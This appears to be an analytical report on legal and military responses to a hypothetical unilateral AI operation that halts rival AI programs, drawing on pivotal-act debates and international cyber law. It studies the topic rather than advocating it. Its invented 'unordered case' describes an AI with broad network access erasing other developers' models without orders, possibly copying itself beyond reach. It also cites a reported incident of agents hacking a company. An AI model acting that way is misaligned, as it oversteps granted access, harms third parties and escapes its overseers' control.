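# Military and Political Retaliation Against a Unilateral AI Operation to Halt Rival AI Programs

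## What the operation would be, and four cases to test

Frontier artificial intelligence (AI) means the most capable AI systems at a given time. A few companies build them, and the United States and China lead the field. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that the idea of a race between the two countries has taken hold among Americans. Someone in that race might use a powerful AI system to stop everyone else's AI development. A private laboratory might do this because it fears its rivals will build something catastrophic, and a government might do it to keep a lead.

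A unilateral operation to halt rival AI programs would interfere with companies and computers that other states regard as theirs to protect. Once those states found out, they would have to decide whether it was a crime, a hostile act or the start of a war, and whom to hold responsible. There is no public record of such an operation, so any prediction of their response has to rely on related evidence, such as international law, military doctrine and the history of sabotage, and on reasoning about hypothetical cases.

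Here, "the operation" means one party, the attacker, using AI to stop or cripple other parties' AI development without their consent. A victim state is one whose AI programs the operation hits. If the attacker is a company, its home state is the country it works from.

### The parts of an AI program

A frontier AI program is built around its model weights, a very large set of numbers that computers adjust during training until the model performs its tasks well. After training, the weights are a file. Anyone with the file and enough suitable hardware can run the model, and a developer who loses every copy has to train it again. Training runs on specialised processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Frontier training requires many thousands of advanced ones, according to Barnett and Scher (2025) in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence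 Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit. The chips sit in data centres that need cooling and a great deal of electricity. The program also needs code, training data and staff who know how to make it all work. Barnett and Scher call part of that knowledge algorithmic secrets.

An operation could reach some of these parts much more easily than others. Weights, code and training data are stored on computers, so an intruder could in principle alter or erase them, though erasure only lasts if it includes the backups. Interfering with training would waste months of work without visibly breaking anything. Chips are physical, but software controls them, and an attack that ruined them would do longer-lasting damage than one that deleted files, because factories would have to make replacements. Rendall and colleagues point out that a large share of the world's advanced chips is made in Taiwan.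 Electricity is a bad target for anyone who wants to limit the harm, because a data centre may share its supply with homes and hospitals. A computer intrusion can't reach the staff, who would still know how they built the last model and could build another unless somebody threatened or hurt them.

Barnett and Scher think that training takes so much hardware that rivals can currently see a good deal of each other's AI projects and could probably sabotage them. They warn that this could change.

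### The pivotal act

The best-known argument for halting rivals by force comes from people who fear AI itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made it in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, to kill everyone unless it is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals its makers intend. He thinks no single builder can prevent this by holding back, because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. He estimates that two years after the leading builder has the means to destroy the world, five others will have it. If all the powerful builders held back together, he argues, they would only gain time unless progress in hardware and software stopped completely worldwide. He thinks building a weak, harmless system would not help either,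 because somebody else would build a strong one.

He concludes that the first builders of AGI, while they are still few, must use it for a "pivotal act", a very large action that prevents anyone else from building an unaligned AGI. His usual example is "burn all GPUs".

Yudkowsky does not advocate burning all GPUs, a caveat that people who quote the example often leave out. Tiny machines would have to find chips across the entire planet, and an AI that could direct them safely would be needlessly hard to align. He picked the example because every pivotal act he knows of lies outside what the public will discuss, and he can honestly say he doesn't advocate this one. But he also calls it only a mild overestimate of the power that a real pivotal act would need, and he insists that no weak pivotal act exists. So even if the builders used a different method, they would still be intervening in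 other people's affairs on roughly that scale.

Elsewhere in the list he remarks that nobody gets a thousand failed tries at burning all GPUs, because "people will notice". He is arguing that an AI cannot learn such a task by trial and error. This report covers what those people would do after noticing.

The idea was circulating before Yudkowsky published his list. Earlier the same year, the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued against it in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), and reported that he had met at least a dozen people who seriously thought that AGI laboratories should shut down other AGI laboratories by force. He divided the possible means into cyber sabotage, physical sabotage, media campaigns to get competitors closed by legal means, and threats.

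Critch agrees that AGI could cause extinction, and that if one group builds a safe AGI while other projects continue, one of those projects will likely build an unsafe one. But he denies that the first group must therefore destroy everyone else's hardware. He argues that long before a company had AGI, it could show its surprising new capabilities to influential outsiders who had doubted them, and those outsiders could help bring in regulation.

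Critch's more original objection is that planning a pivotal act causes harm before the act takes place. A laboratory with such a plan has to hire people willing to take an adversarial stance toward the rest of the world. When some of them later leave for other employers, competitors learn that the laboratory is willing to invade their property. Competitors also begin to fear for their physical safety, since an attack on hardware could go wrong and injure someone, so they race harder and take more risks. Critch also expects pressure inside the laboratory to use the technology quickly, before rivals can shut the project down or defend themselves.

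Critch was writing about laboratories and similar institutions, but it seems fair to extend his argument to governments, which have more to fear and much greater means of doing harm. A state that believed a foreign laboratory meant to disable its AI industry could act before the operation began.

Commenters on the post objected that Critch had listed the drawbacks of one plan without showing that any other plan was better. One wrote that supporters of pivotal acts disagree with Critch because they are much more pessimistic about persuading global institutions, not because they have made a logical error, and added that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan". Another supposed that many supporters would admit that a pivotal act is unlikely to work but would consider regulation even less likely to.

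The reply is right that a list of drawbacks cannot settle a choice between two bad options. But a proper comparison would also have to include what happens afterward to the attacker and everyone else, and neither Critch's post nor these replies work that out. The commenter who complained about the missing plan agreed about the downsides of advocating such acts. Another thought it really important that if a private laboratory tries to stop everyone else, "they will notice and get mad at you". Whether the plan reduces danger at all depends heavily on how angry the others get and what weapons they use.

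### A company, a government, or an agreed ban

The operation differs from treaty enforcement because the target state has not consented to it, though either might shut down the same data centre. Barnett and Scher want states to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI work, and eventually to use it for a worldwide halt by agreement. A state that joined such a halt and then broke it could object to the penalty, but it would already have accepted the rules and their enforcement. Barnett and Scher contrast this with a national project in which the United States government races ahead and establishes unilateral control over AI development worldwide. They rate the risk of war as low under the agreed halt and high under the national project, and they count the breaking of international norms among the project's drawbacks.

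Those ratings are the judgement of Barnett and Scher, who openly favour the halt. But the ratings rest on a sensible premise, that states tolerate a great deal from an arrangement they helped to make. Barnett and Scher also rate the risk of war as high in a world where states hold back each other's AI by threatening sabotage, an idea close to the 2025 thesis of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

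Consent has to come from the state being targeted. If thirty countries agree on a ban and enforce it against a country that never joined, they may feel that they are upholding the law, while the target sees foreigners attacking its industry. Critch's position raises this problem, but he does not discuss it. He thinks humanity should have tools for destroying hardware in an emergency, but that AGI companies should not be the ones planning to build them. One of his emergencies is an irresponsible nation developing AGI unsafely, and that nation would presumably not have consented.

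The main practical difference between a company and a government is how a victim can respond. A company has no army or embassies, and its home state's police can reach its staff and computers, so the victim's first demand will probably go to the home state. A government can defend itself and hit back, and there is no higher authority to complain to. The distinction is less clear when the government pays for the company's research, has officials working in the building, or knew about the plan and let it go ahead. A victim state may not be able to tell which of these is true.

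### Discovery in time to respond

The victim state can retaliate only if it discovers the operation while it can still respond, and there are good reasons to think it would. An operation that erased every AI model in a country would leave that country with its missiles, warships, banks and diplomats, and a motive to use them. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a state could eliminate a rival's AI program at all. They find it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough, and they note that the two leading AI countries both have nuclear weapons.

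The same paper also reports a contrary worry among some analysts, that a sufficiently advanced AI could find and destroy an enemy's missile submarines and mobile launchers, or run a missile defence that lets nothing through. It cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures would defeat such attempts and that even a superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome them. Whoever is right, disarming a nuclear power is a separate and far larger task than wrecking its AI laboratories. An attacker that could only wreck the laboratories would still face an angry opponent able to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

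An intrusion could also lead to war before the target state discovers it. The state may enter a crisis with systems that no longer work as it expects, which Rendall and colleagues list among the ways AI competition could cause war by miscalculation.

### Four cases

The following cases and all their numbers are invented. Each has at least one nuclear-armed victim state, because the hardest questions involve such states.

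In the quiet case, a government's intelligence service uses an AI system to degrade training at one laboratory in a rival state for eight months. Both states have nuclear weapons. The laboratory's new models keep turning out worse than its researchers predicted, and the researchers blame their own methods. The interference damages no equipment and injures nobody. The laboratory loses about a year of progress and two billion dollars, and the rival state's defence ministry, which had planned to use the next model, has to postpone a program.

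In the deletion case, the attacker is a private laboratory that has told nobody in its own government. Overnight, its AI erases the models and backups of eleven developers in five countries. One of these countries is a nuclear-armed rival of the laboratory's home state, and two are allies of the home state. The developers still have working chips and skilled staff, so they can train new models in six months to a year. Businesses that relied on the lost models go without them for weeks, but nobody is hurt.

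The chip case also begins with a private laboratory acting alone, but its AI ruins AI chips worldwide, sparing only the laboratory's own. Some of the ruined chips were in hospitals, and doctors link fourteen deaths in the first week to failed systems. Others belonged to armed forces. One nuclear-armed state's military used them to process satellite and radar images, and for six hours its missile-warning officers have to work with poorer information than usual. Replacing the chips will take years.

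The unordered case has the same losses in the same five countries as the deletion case, but nobody at the laboratory ordered the deletions. Staff had given the AI a broad task and wide access to networks, and it carried out the deletions on its own. This is less far-fetched than it once seemed. Rendall and colleagues already see evidence of AI systems knowingly breaking the rules meant to constrain them, and they cite reports of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face.

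A victim state's response will depend as much on what it knows as on what it has lost. Times in the table run from the day the victim first realises that someone has interfered, which in the quiet case comes at the end of the eight months.

| Case | What the victim knows after a day | What the victim knows after a month |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Someone tampered with training. It could be an employee, a competitor or a foreign state. | Its intelligence service is confident that the rival government did it, but cannot publish the proof without exposing a source. |
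| Deletion | Developers in five countries lost everything on the same night. One well-known laboratory abroad lost nothing. | The laboratory has admitted the act and says that it was preventing a catastrophe. Its home state denies any knowledge, and the victim cannot check the denial. |
| Chip | Chips are failing everywhere, patients have died, and military systems have failed. An armed attack might be about to follow. | No attack followed. Investigators have traced the damage to the laboratory. The role of the home state is in dispute. |
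| Unordered | The same as in the deletion case. | The laboratory says that its AI acted without orders and has handed over its records. The victim cannot tell whether they are complete. |

The deletion case and the unordered case differ only in intention, so comparing them isolates its effect. The chip case adds physical damage and deaths. The quiet case changes both the attacker and the degree of secrecy, so either change could explain a different answer there.

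By a strict definition, these are probably not pivotal acts. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, a post on the same network of forums, criticizes the use of the term for actions that only delay AGI by a few years or decades. The quiet and deletion cases would delay rival programs by a year at most. The halt in the chip case would last only until factories replaced the lost chips, unless the attacker also stopped the factories. An attacker who wanted a permanent halt would therefore have to strike again or police the world's computers indefinitely. Any victim state could work this out, so it would be responding both to the damage already done and to the next operation, which it would have good reason to expect.

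## Whether it is an act of war: use of force and armed attack

A government that discovers the operation may well call it an act of war, but the phrase is political, and international law attaches no fixed consequences to it. Lawyers use two narrower terms, "use of force" and "armed attack". A use of force is illegal unless an exception applies. An armed attack is graver and gives the victim the right to use force in self-defense.

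Governments nearly always give a legal reason when they use force, and their allies usually want one before joining in. Although the operation's legal classification will not decide what an angry nuclear power does, a victim state with a weak legal case would have fewer partners and more reason to choose a milder response.

### The two thresholds

Both terms come from the United Nations Charter of 1945. Article 2(4) requires members to refrain "in their international relations from the threat or use of force against the ...", or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. The ban applies between states, so a private laboratory breaks it only if a state is responsible for the laboratory's actions. For now, we can assume that the home state is responsible in the deletion and chip cases and consider only the damage.

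Article 51 of the Charter preserves "the inherent right of individual or collective self-defense if an armed attack occurs" "until the Security Council has taken measures necessary to maintain international peace and security". Under collective self-defense, other states may help the victim.

The Charter defines neither term. According to *Use of force*, an entry in an online legal handbook from the Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a NATO-accredited research centre, the Charter's drafters rejected a wider ban and confined it to armed force, leaving out political and economic pressure. A trade embargo that ruins an industry is therefore not a use of force, and the attacker in the quiet case would argue that its operation was no worse than an embargo.

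In 1986, the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, distinguished between a use of force and an armed attack. Nicaragua had sued the United States for arming rebels against its government, among other things. The Court found that supplying weapons to rebels could be a use of force without being an armed attack. It held that only "the most grave" uses of force are armed attacks, distinguished by their "scale and effects". The Lieber Institute's *The Evolving Interpretation of the Use of Force in Cyber Operations* explains that scale is the extent of the attack, and effects are the nature and severity of its consequences.

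On the Court's reading, a state can suffer an illegal use of force and still have no right to respond with force. The United States has consistently argued instead that any illegal use of force permits self-defence, a position that CCDCOE's *Self defence* calls an outlier. This view would make it easier for Washington to justify an armed response to an operation against American laboratories, but the victim of an operation by an American laboratory could cite it against the United States.

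### Cyber operations and the Tallinn Manual

In 2007 hostile cyber operations, mostly from Russian territory, hit Estonia. Government lawyers had no ready answer when asked whether this was a use of force or an armed attack, according to *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum* (Schmitt and Pakkam, 2024), a survey of what states have since said on the question. (*Jus ad bellum* is the law on when states may use force.) In 2009 the CCDCOE began a project for a group of experts to work out the law. The group published the *Tallinn Manual* in 2013, and a second edition followed in 2017, both edited by Schmitt. The manual is not binding, because only states can make international law, but many governments have drawn on it in forming their own views.

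Rule 68 of the 2017 edition applies Article 2(4) to cyber operations. Under Rule 69, a cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would count as one. Just Security's *Germany's Positions on International Law in Cyberspace Part II* points out that the Court had used that standard to identify armed attacks, and the experts adapted it for the lower threshold of use of force. The two categories therefore share a test and differ only in the degree of harm required. Nobody has quantified that degree, and Finland's government thinks it is impossible to do so.

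For unclear cases the experts listed factors that states would probably weigh:

- how severe the consequences are;
- how quickly and how directly they follow;
- how deeply the operation intrudes, and how easily anyone can measure the harm;
- whether the operation is military in character, and how far a state is involved;
- whether the law generally permits acts of that type.

Norway's government uses almost the same list and adds the nature of the target. In the quiet case, several factors support the victim's claim, because a foreign intelligence service ran the operation and its AI interfered with the laboratory's training for eight months. But the harm came slowly and is hard to measure. The Congressional Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace* (2024) explains that the more quantifiable the consequences are, the more a state's interest counts as affected. The victim's lost year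 is an estimate that depends on how good its model would have been without the interference.

Stuxnet is the closest real precedent. Researchers discovered this malicious program in 2010, after it had damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, and most observers believe that the United States and Israel built it. The experts behind the first *Tallinn Manual* agreed that it was a use of force but split over whether it was an armed attack, with some holding that the damage to the centrifuges was enough. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors, note in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* that no state, including Iran, had ever claimed that Stuxnet was a use of force. A government can therefore suffer physical sabotage of a program it values highly and still decide not to make a legal claim that experts would support.

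### When nothing physical breaks

Every state that has addressed the question considers the consequences of a cyber operation, and Schmitt and Pakkam found wide agreement that substantial harm to people or extensive damage to objects is enough. States disagree about operations that stop equipment from working or destroy data but leave the equipment physically intact.

Some argue that a cyber operation can be a use of force even if it causes no physical damage, because modern societies depend so heavily on computers that an attacker can shut down essential services without breaking anything. Ireland's government adds that a treaty must be read in the light of its purpose, so the absence of physical damage should not be decisive. However, the drafters of the UN Charter restricted its ban to armed force, and little state practice supports a broader reading. A lower threshold would also give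 states more occasions to claim a right to fight. Finland similarly says that any interpretation should serve the Charter's aim of preventing escalation.

Deletion raises a further difficulty because the developers' machines still work and only files are missing. If force requires physical damage, then blowing up one room of servers is a use of force but erasing models worth billions is not. The type of damage was not at issue when Iran bombarded data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks Amazon Data Centers Legal Analysis* treats the bombardment as the undeniable start of an armed conflict with both countries. Lawyers have a parallel argument about the rules that apply once a war has begun, and *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026) examines how states differ over the meaning of "attack" and "data".

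The positions in the following table come mostly from the CCDCOE entry. The last column covers the breach of another state's sovereignty, a lesser wrong. It draws mainly on *International Law and Cyberspace* (Visek, 2024), a lecture Richard Visek gave as acting legal adviser to the US State Department, and *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026).

| State or body | When a cyber operation is force | When an intrusion breaches sovereignty |
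|---|---|---|
| United States (2021) | When it causes death, injury or significant destruction, as a bomb or missile would. Context, target and intent also matter. | Undecided. The government says that it is still studying the question. |
| United Kingdom (2021, 2022) | When it has the same or similar effects as physical force. | Never by itself. The UK sees no separate rule of sovereignty for cyber operations. |
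| France (2019) | When its effects resemble those of conventional weapons, and possibly without physical effects, depending on its origin, depth and target. | At any unauthorised access. |
| Germany (2021) | When scale and effects match those of physical force. Most malicious operations fall outside. | When it causes physical effects and harm. Negligible effects do not count. |
| Netherlands (2019) | When scale and effects match. A very serious economic impact might also be enough. | In some cases, though the precise boundaries remain unsettled. |
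| China (2021) | The CCDCOE's July 2024 collection has no Chinese entry on force. | A broad view that stresses state control over information and infrastructure. |
| African Union (2024) | When it should cause damage, injury or death comparable to physical force. Permanently disabling critical infrastructure or civilian objects may also count. | At any unauthorised access by a state. |

The collection provides uneven evidence about how states would respond. China is a likely victim state, but its published paper concerns sovereignty, so outsiders can only guess what it would count as force. By contrast, 27 of the 32 NATO allies had stated views by early 2026, either alone or through a European Union declaration of November 2024, according to ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, a report on a CCDCOE paper. Many of them would give some weight to severe economic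 harm when judging whether an operation counts as force.

Most of these positions also date from before AI models became as valuable as they are now. Kurosaki notes that the British government now calls AI computing infrastructure "critical strategic assets", and that a US executive order of June 2026 directs federal agencies to prioritize defending AI systems as critical national infrastructure. A government that had just lost such assets would look for the broadest reading its earlier statements allow. US Defense Department lawyers warned in 2020 that a state targeted by an American cyber operation might disagree with the American view that the operation was not a use of force.

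### Intervention and breach of sovereignty

An operation below the threshold of force can still be illegal, because international law forbids one state to intervene in another's affairs. To be unlawful on this ground, the intervention must be coercive and concern something the other state is entitled to decide for itself, such as its political or economic system.

Coercion is the harder element to show here. Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder NATO Response Options to Potential Russia Cyber Attacks* gives the example of a cyber operation that hurts a small ally's economy so badly that it effectively forces the ally to vote a certain way in NATO's council. In the quiet case, the attacker demands nothing and the victim does not know that anyone is interfering. In Kurosaki's view, secretly corrupting training data does not take away a state's freedom to choose its policies. The African Union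 (2024), in the common position of its 55 members, defines coercion more loosely, as a policy designed to impose restraints on another state's will. Under this definition, the attempt need not succeed or remove all choice, so the deletion case probably qualifies, since the laboratory meant to stop five countries' AI development regardless of their wishes.

If the laboratory had warned everyone to stop or lose their models, that would clearly be coercion under any definition. A warning would therefore weaken the laboratory's legal position, even though it might seem more decent.

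Someone would also have to show that AI development is a matter for the state. Corn and Jensen think this may depend on whether the corrupted data is private or public. Governments have been strengthening their case through national initiatives to build AI capabilities free of foreign control. By January 2026 there were nearly 130 of these in more than 50 countries, according to an index Kurosaki cites.

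Corn and Jensen's conclusion matters most for the quiet case, because they considered almost exactly that operation, secretly sabotaging China's AI development by corrupting its training data. They thought it was unlikely to be a use of force but might be an unlawful intervention, depending on the data and the intended result. They also concluded that the United States could design an operation carefully enough to break no rule of international law, though they said they did not advocate one.

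Whether they are right depends on what counts as a breach of sovereignty. For France and the African Union, the intrusion itself is a breach, so the quiet case would be unlawful however carefully it was designed. Most Western states require some harmful effect, and here the harm is a model that turned out worse than its makers had hoped. A victim that cannot show a breach may not take countermeasures, which are normally illegal acts that the law permits in response to another state's wrong. The American and British positions leave both countries' intelligence services free to enter foreign networks but, as Kurosaki argues, give American and British laboratories little legal protection against similar intrusions.

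### Self-defence and the allies

A victim of an armed attack may use force only if its reply is necessary and proportionate, two conditions that the International Court of Justice has confirmed several times since 1986. Necessity means that nothing short of force would stop the attack or prevent another. Proportionality limits the reply to the force needed for that purpose, which may cause more or less damage than the attack did. The reply need not use the same means as the attack. Israel and Finland say that a state may answer a sufficiently grave cyber operation with armed force.

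Timing is the victim's biggest difficulty in claiming self-defence. In the deletion case, the damage is complete by morning. A missile strike on the laboratory a month later cannot bring the models back, and self-defence does not extend to punishment. A better argument for the victim is that the attack is unfinished, since the laboratory still has the AI that erased the models and would need to use it again to make the halt last. Lawyers who accept self-defence against imminent attacks could find this persuasive, provided that the first operation was grave enough to count as an armed attack and not just as costly property damage.

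The deletion case is weak on that point. CCDCOE's *Scenario 03*, a hypothetical about a power grid, takes the view that a lack of destructive effects weighs strongly against classifying an operation as an armed attack. The Tallinn experts disagreed about a similar problem, a cyber operation that crashes a major stock exchange. Some could not regard financial loss as the kind of damage an armed attack requires, while others thought catastrophic effects would be enough.

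If the deletions were not an armed attack, a missile strike in response almost certainly would be one. The home state would then have the right of self-defence and could ask its allies for help. Both sides could believe they were defending themselves.

Allies may use force in collective self-defence only if the victim declares that it has suffered an armed attack and asks for their help. In Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, NATO members commit to treating an armed attack on one as an attack on all. Each ally takes the action it thinks necessary, which may but need not include armed force. NATO leaders agreed in 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger Article 5, to be decided case by case, and in 2021 that a series of significant cyberattacks might together amount to an armed attack. NATO's doctrine uses the scale and effects test, but NATO has set no fixed threshold. The Congressional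 Research Service observed in 2024 that NATO did not define cyberattacks as clear military action.

Two of the victim states in the deletion case are allies of the home state. If all three belonged to NATO, the alliance would have to decide whether one member had attacked two others. NATO decides by consensus, so the home state could block the finding.

### Where lawyers would agree about the cases

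| Case | Where most lawyers would agree | Where they would split |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | It was not an armed attack, and probably not a use of force, because nothing broke and nobody was hurt. | Whether it broke any rule. France and the African Union would object to the intrusion itself. Others would look for coercion or a serious harmful effect. |
| Deletion | It was illegal, at least as a breach of sovereignty for the many states that recognise such a rule. It was probably not an armed attack. | Whether losing data or suffering economic harm can amount to force, and whether the laboratory coerced anyone. |
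| Chip | It was a use of force, because equipment was ruined and people died. | Whether it was an armed attack on each victim state, and whether a state could still use force after a month. |

The chip case would be the easiest to present as an armed attack, though that claim is open to doubt. The fourteen deaths occurred in several countries, so some victim states may have had only one or two, and a hospital's lack of a backup may have contributed. The laboratory did not mean to kill anyone, and the United States treats intent as one factor. The nuclear-armed state whose missile-warning officers lost information for six hours has the strongest claim. Poland and the African Union both give disabling a missile defence system as an example of possible force, and France says the same of penetrating military systems to compromise French defences. In the first hours, that nuclear-armed state could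 also argue that the blackout was the start of a larger attack.

### The plea of necessity

The Charter has no exception for preventing a catastrophe, which is the laboratory's defence in the deletion case. The Security Council may authorise force, but the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom can each veto a resolution. A home state that wanted to defend the operation would probably turn first to the plea of necessity, which excuses an otherwise illegal act. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions for this plea in Article 25 of its 2001 articles on state responsibility.

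The state must have been protecting an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. Its population's survival is an essential interest, and extinction is a grave peril. Imminence is harder to establish. In a 1997 case before the International Court of Justice, Hungary pleaded necessity for abandoning a Danube dam project it had agreed to build with Czechoslovakia, arguing that the project threatened its water supply. The Court rejected the plea but accepted that a distant peril can be imminent if it is already certain to occur. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's view of artificial general intelligence would say that its danger meets this test. But the home state would have to prove that the peril is certain, and a sincere belief would not be enough when experts disagree so widely about the danger.

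The act must also have been the only way to avert the peril. Under the Commission's commentary, the plea fails if the state had other lawful means, even if they were more costly or less convenient. Persuading influential outsiders, as Critch proposes, and agreeing on a worldwide halt, as Barnett and Scher propose, are both lawful. The attacker would reply that neither could have worked in time, which would be more convincing if it had first tried both and shut down its own frontier AI program.

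The next condition is that the act must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states it harms. The quiet case meets this condition best, since it set back only one laboratory, by about a year. The attacker could also argue that the catastrophe would have killed the people of the harmed states too, so the attack served their interests. But this would persuade only people who already accept that the catastrophe was coming.

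A state also cannot plead necessity if it helped cause the danger, and nearly every attacker would fail this condition. The Court found that Hungary had failed it too. The operation requires a very capable AI, so the attacker will almost always be a leading participant in the race that it calls an emergency. A state that had long campaigned for a halt and had acquired its AI from somebody else might escape this objection.

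A plea of necessity cannot excuse a breach of a peremptory norm, one of the few rules from which no state may depart, and lawyers often count the ban on force as such a norm. If so, the plea is unavailable in the chip case. It could still help in the quiet case, but the attacker there might have broken no rule, and to plead necessity it would have to admit what it had done. Even a successful plea could leave it owing compensation. The African Union has reserved its position on the plea in cyberspace, so its 55 member states have not committed themselves to accepting it there.

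### Anticipatory self-defence

The home state might instead claim self-defence against an attack that had not yet happened. Self-defence, unlike necessity, can justify force, so in principle this argument could cover even the chip case.

The argument first requires an armed attack by another state. A laboratory that trains a dangerous model by mistake is not attacking anyone, even if the model later kills people, and its government is not planning an attack either. Corn and Jensen considered whether China's AI development could count as an imminent armed attack on the United States and thought it extremely unlikely. The argument is stronger if the rival's government plans to use the finished system as a weapon.

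The attack must then be imminent. The United States and Israel accept self-defence against imminent attacks. The African Union calls the idea controversial and emphasises that Article 51 applies "if an armed attack occurs". Most of the Tallinn experts were more permissive and would let a state act when it has its last realistic chance to defend itself, even if the attack is some way off. A state that strikes a rival's AI program could argue that its last chance comes before the rival finishes training. But those experts also required that the rival be clearly committed to attacking, and wanting a powerful model is not such a commitment.

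Even if both of these are in place, the response must be necessary and proportionate, which rules out an operation against everyone. The operation in the deletion case hit allies as well as a rival, and nobody could plausibly accuse all five countries of preparing an attack.

The claim might hold in a situation much narrower than any of the invented cases. Suppose a government has announced that it will use a new model to disable its neighbour's nuclear forces. Talks have failed, and training will finish within days. If the neighbour then sabotaged that one training run, most lawyers who accept anticipatory self-defence would have trouble condemning the sabotage.

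The victims of the operation could make the same argument with better evidence. They would already know the attacker was willing to strike, because it had done so once.

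## Who answers for it: a government, a company, or an AI acting without orders

The legal argument so far depends on the home state being responsible for the laboratory. In the deletion case, the home state denies that it is. Even a month after the attack, the victim state doesn't know whether the attack came from a hostile government or only from a group of employees who told nobody.

Technical attribution establishes whose computers, software and staff carried out an operation, while legal attribution establishes which state, if any, is legally responsible for it. Investigators can complete the technical attribution and still be unable to identify a responsible state, because server logs record what a program did but not who in a ministry approved it.

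A government that takes countermeasures bears the legal risk of being wrong about who is responsible. If the victim disables the home state's official networks, and it later emerges that the laboratory acted alone and the home state had not neglected any duty, the victim has broken international law.

### When a company's act becomes a state's act

The International Law Commission (2001) set out the rules on when a state is responsible for an act in the same articles that cover the plea of necessity, with a commentary on each article. The UN General Assembly took note of the articles that December. States have never turned them into a treaty, but international courts rely on them. A state is generally not responsible for what private people and companies do, but four exceptions matter here.

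| Rule | When the conduct counts as the state's | What it would take in the deletion case |
|---|---|---|
| State organs (Article 4) | The actor is part of the government. | The laboratory is a government agency, formally or in practice. |
| Delegated authority (Article 5) | The law gives a private body some governmental power, and the body is using it. Private firms that guard prisons are an example. | The law empowers the laboratory to carry out cyber operations for the state. |
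| Instruction or control (Article 8) | The actor follows the state's instructions, or works under its direction or control. | Officials ordered the deletions or ran the operation. |
| Later adoption (Article 11) | The state acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own. | The home state takes over the operation or its purpose after the fact. |

Control would be the most disputed issue, and the International Court of Justice set a demanding standard for it in the Nicaragua case. The Court held that financing, training and equipping the rebels, and even helping to select their targets, did not make the United States responsible for their abuses of civilians. Nicaragua would have had to show that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. In 1999 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a looser test, "overall control", to organised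 armed groups, but the International Court of Justice declined to adopt it as a general rule in 2007. A victim state would prefer the looser test, but even the tribunal's reasoning fits a software company badly, because a company is not an armed group with a military chain of command.

Under the Commission's commentary, a state is also not responsible for everything a corporation does merely because the state set it up and owns its shares.

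These rules concern people and organisations, and in law an AI system is neither. If the AI acted without orders, a lawyer would therefore focus on whoever put it to work. That was a company, so the home state can say that the operation was private. A government that ran the AI itself would have a much weaker excuse. Under Article 7, a state answers for its officials even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions, and it would be strange if a ministry had to answer for a soldier who disobeyed orders but not for an AI that did. Whether the state must have acted with intent depends on the rule it broke.

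### The duty to stop harm from one's own territory

A state that had no part in an operation may still be responsible for failing to prevent it. In 1946, mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships and killed dozens of sailors. The International Court of Justice never determined who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about the minefield and had not warned the ships. The Court said that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate other states' rights.

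The same judgment would help a victim state prove its case. The Court allowed more reliance on circumstantial evidence because a country can't easily investigate inside another's borders. But it also warned that control over a territory does not by itself prove knowledge of everything that happens there. In the deletion case, the victim would need evidence beyond the laboratory's location, such as officials' visits to it or unusual precautions the home state took shortly before the attack.

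Lawyers call this duty due diligence. It requires reasonable efforts, so a state that makes them has complied even if the harm occurs. States disagree about whether it binds them in cyberspace. In 2015 a group of government experts at the UN included a version of it in a list of voluntary norms. Germany, France and the Netherlands regard it as binding, while the United Kingdom has said there is too little state practice to establish a specific rule for cyberspace. Where the duty applies, the victim may respond to the home state's failure to act. That failure is a smaller wrong than erasing eleven developers' models, so it justifies a smaller response.

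Some governments go further and accept the "unwilling or unable" doctrine. Under it, a state that has suffered an armed attack by a private group may use force against the group inside another country, without that country's consent, if that country's government will not or cannot stop the group. The United States relied on the doctrine in September 2014 to justify strikes on Islamic State in Syria. The UN Charter does not mention it, and Mexico and Brazil are among the states that object to it, because they fear it lets strong states decide for themselves when a weaker one has failed.

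The "unwilling or unable" doctrine would give the victim little help in the deletion case. The attack probably falls below the threshold for self-defence, and a functioning home state can send police to the laboratory to switch off its machines. If the home state refused, the victim could at least call it unwilling. If the AI acted without orders and had copied itself onto computers that neither the laboratory nor the police could find, the home state could be truly unable to stop it. But some of those computers might be in the victim's own territory, and bombing the laboratory would not remove the copies.

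### Changing one fact at a time

In both cases as they stand, the laboratory's conduct is not attributable to the home state. Each of the following changes would strengthen the victim's argument, some more than others.

A defence contract does not by itself make a laboratory an arm of the state. According to the Commission's commentary, a state that gives a private body lawful instructions does not generally assume the risk that the body will carry them out unlawfully. A contract to analyse satellite images would therefore not make the state responsible for the laboratory's operation against its rivals. A contract to conduct offensive cyber operations might, if the law had delegated that power to the laboratory. The state would then be responsible even if the laboratory exceeded its orders.

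This contract could matter most if the AI acted without orders. The ministry might have asked the laboratory to enter certain foreign networks, and the AI might have gone on to erase the models while carrying out that assignment. The home state would have to show that the deletions clearly went beyond the assignment. The victim would probably never see the contract, so it would know only that a military contractor's AI had wiped out its industry.

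If the home state knew about the plan, the deletions would still be the laboratory's act, because knowing about a plan is not the same as controlling it. But the state would probably have breached its duty of due diligence, and more warning would make the breach worse. It could have closed the laboratory with a week's notice, but perhaps not with an hour's.

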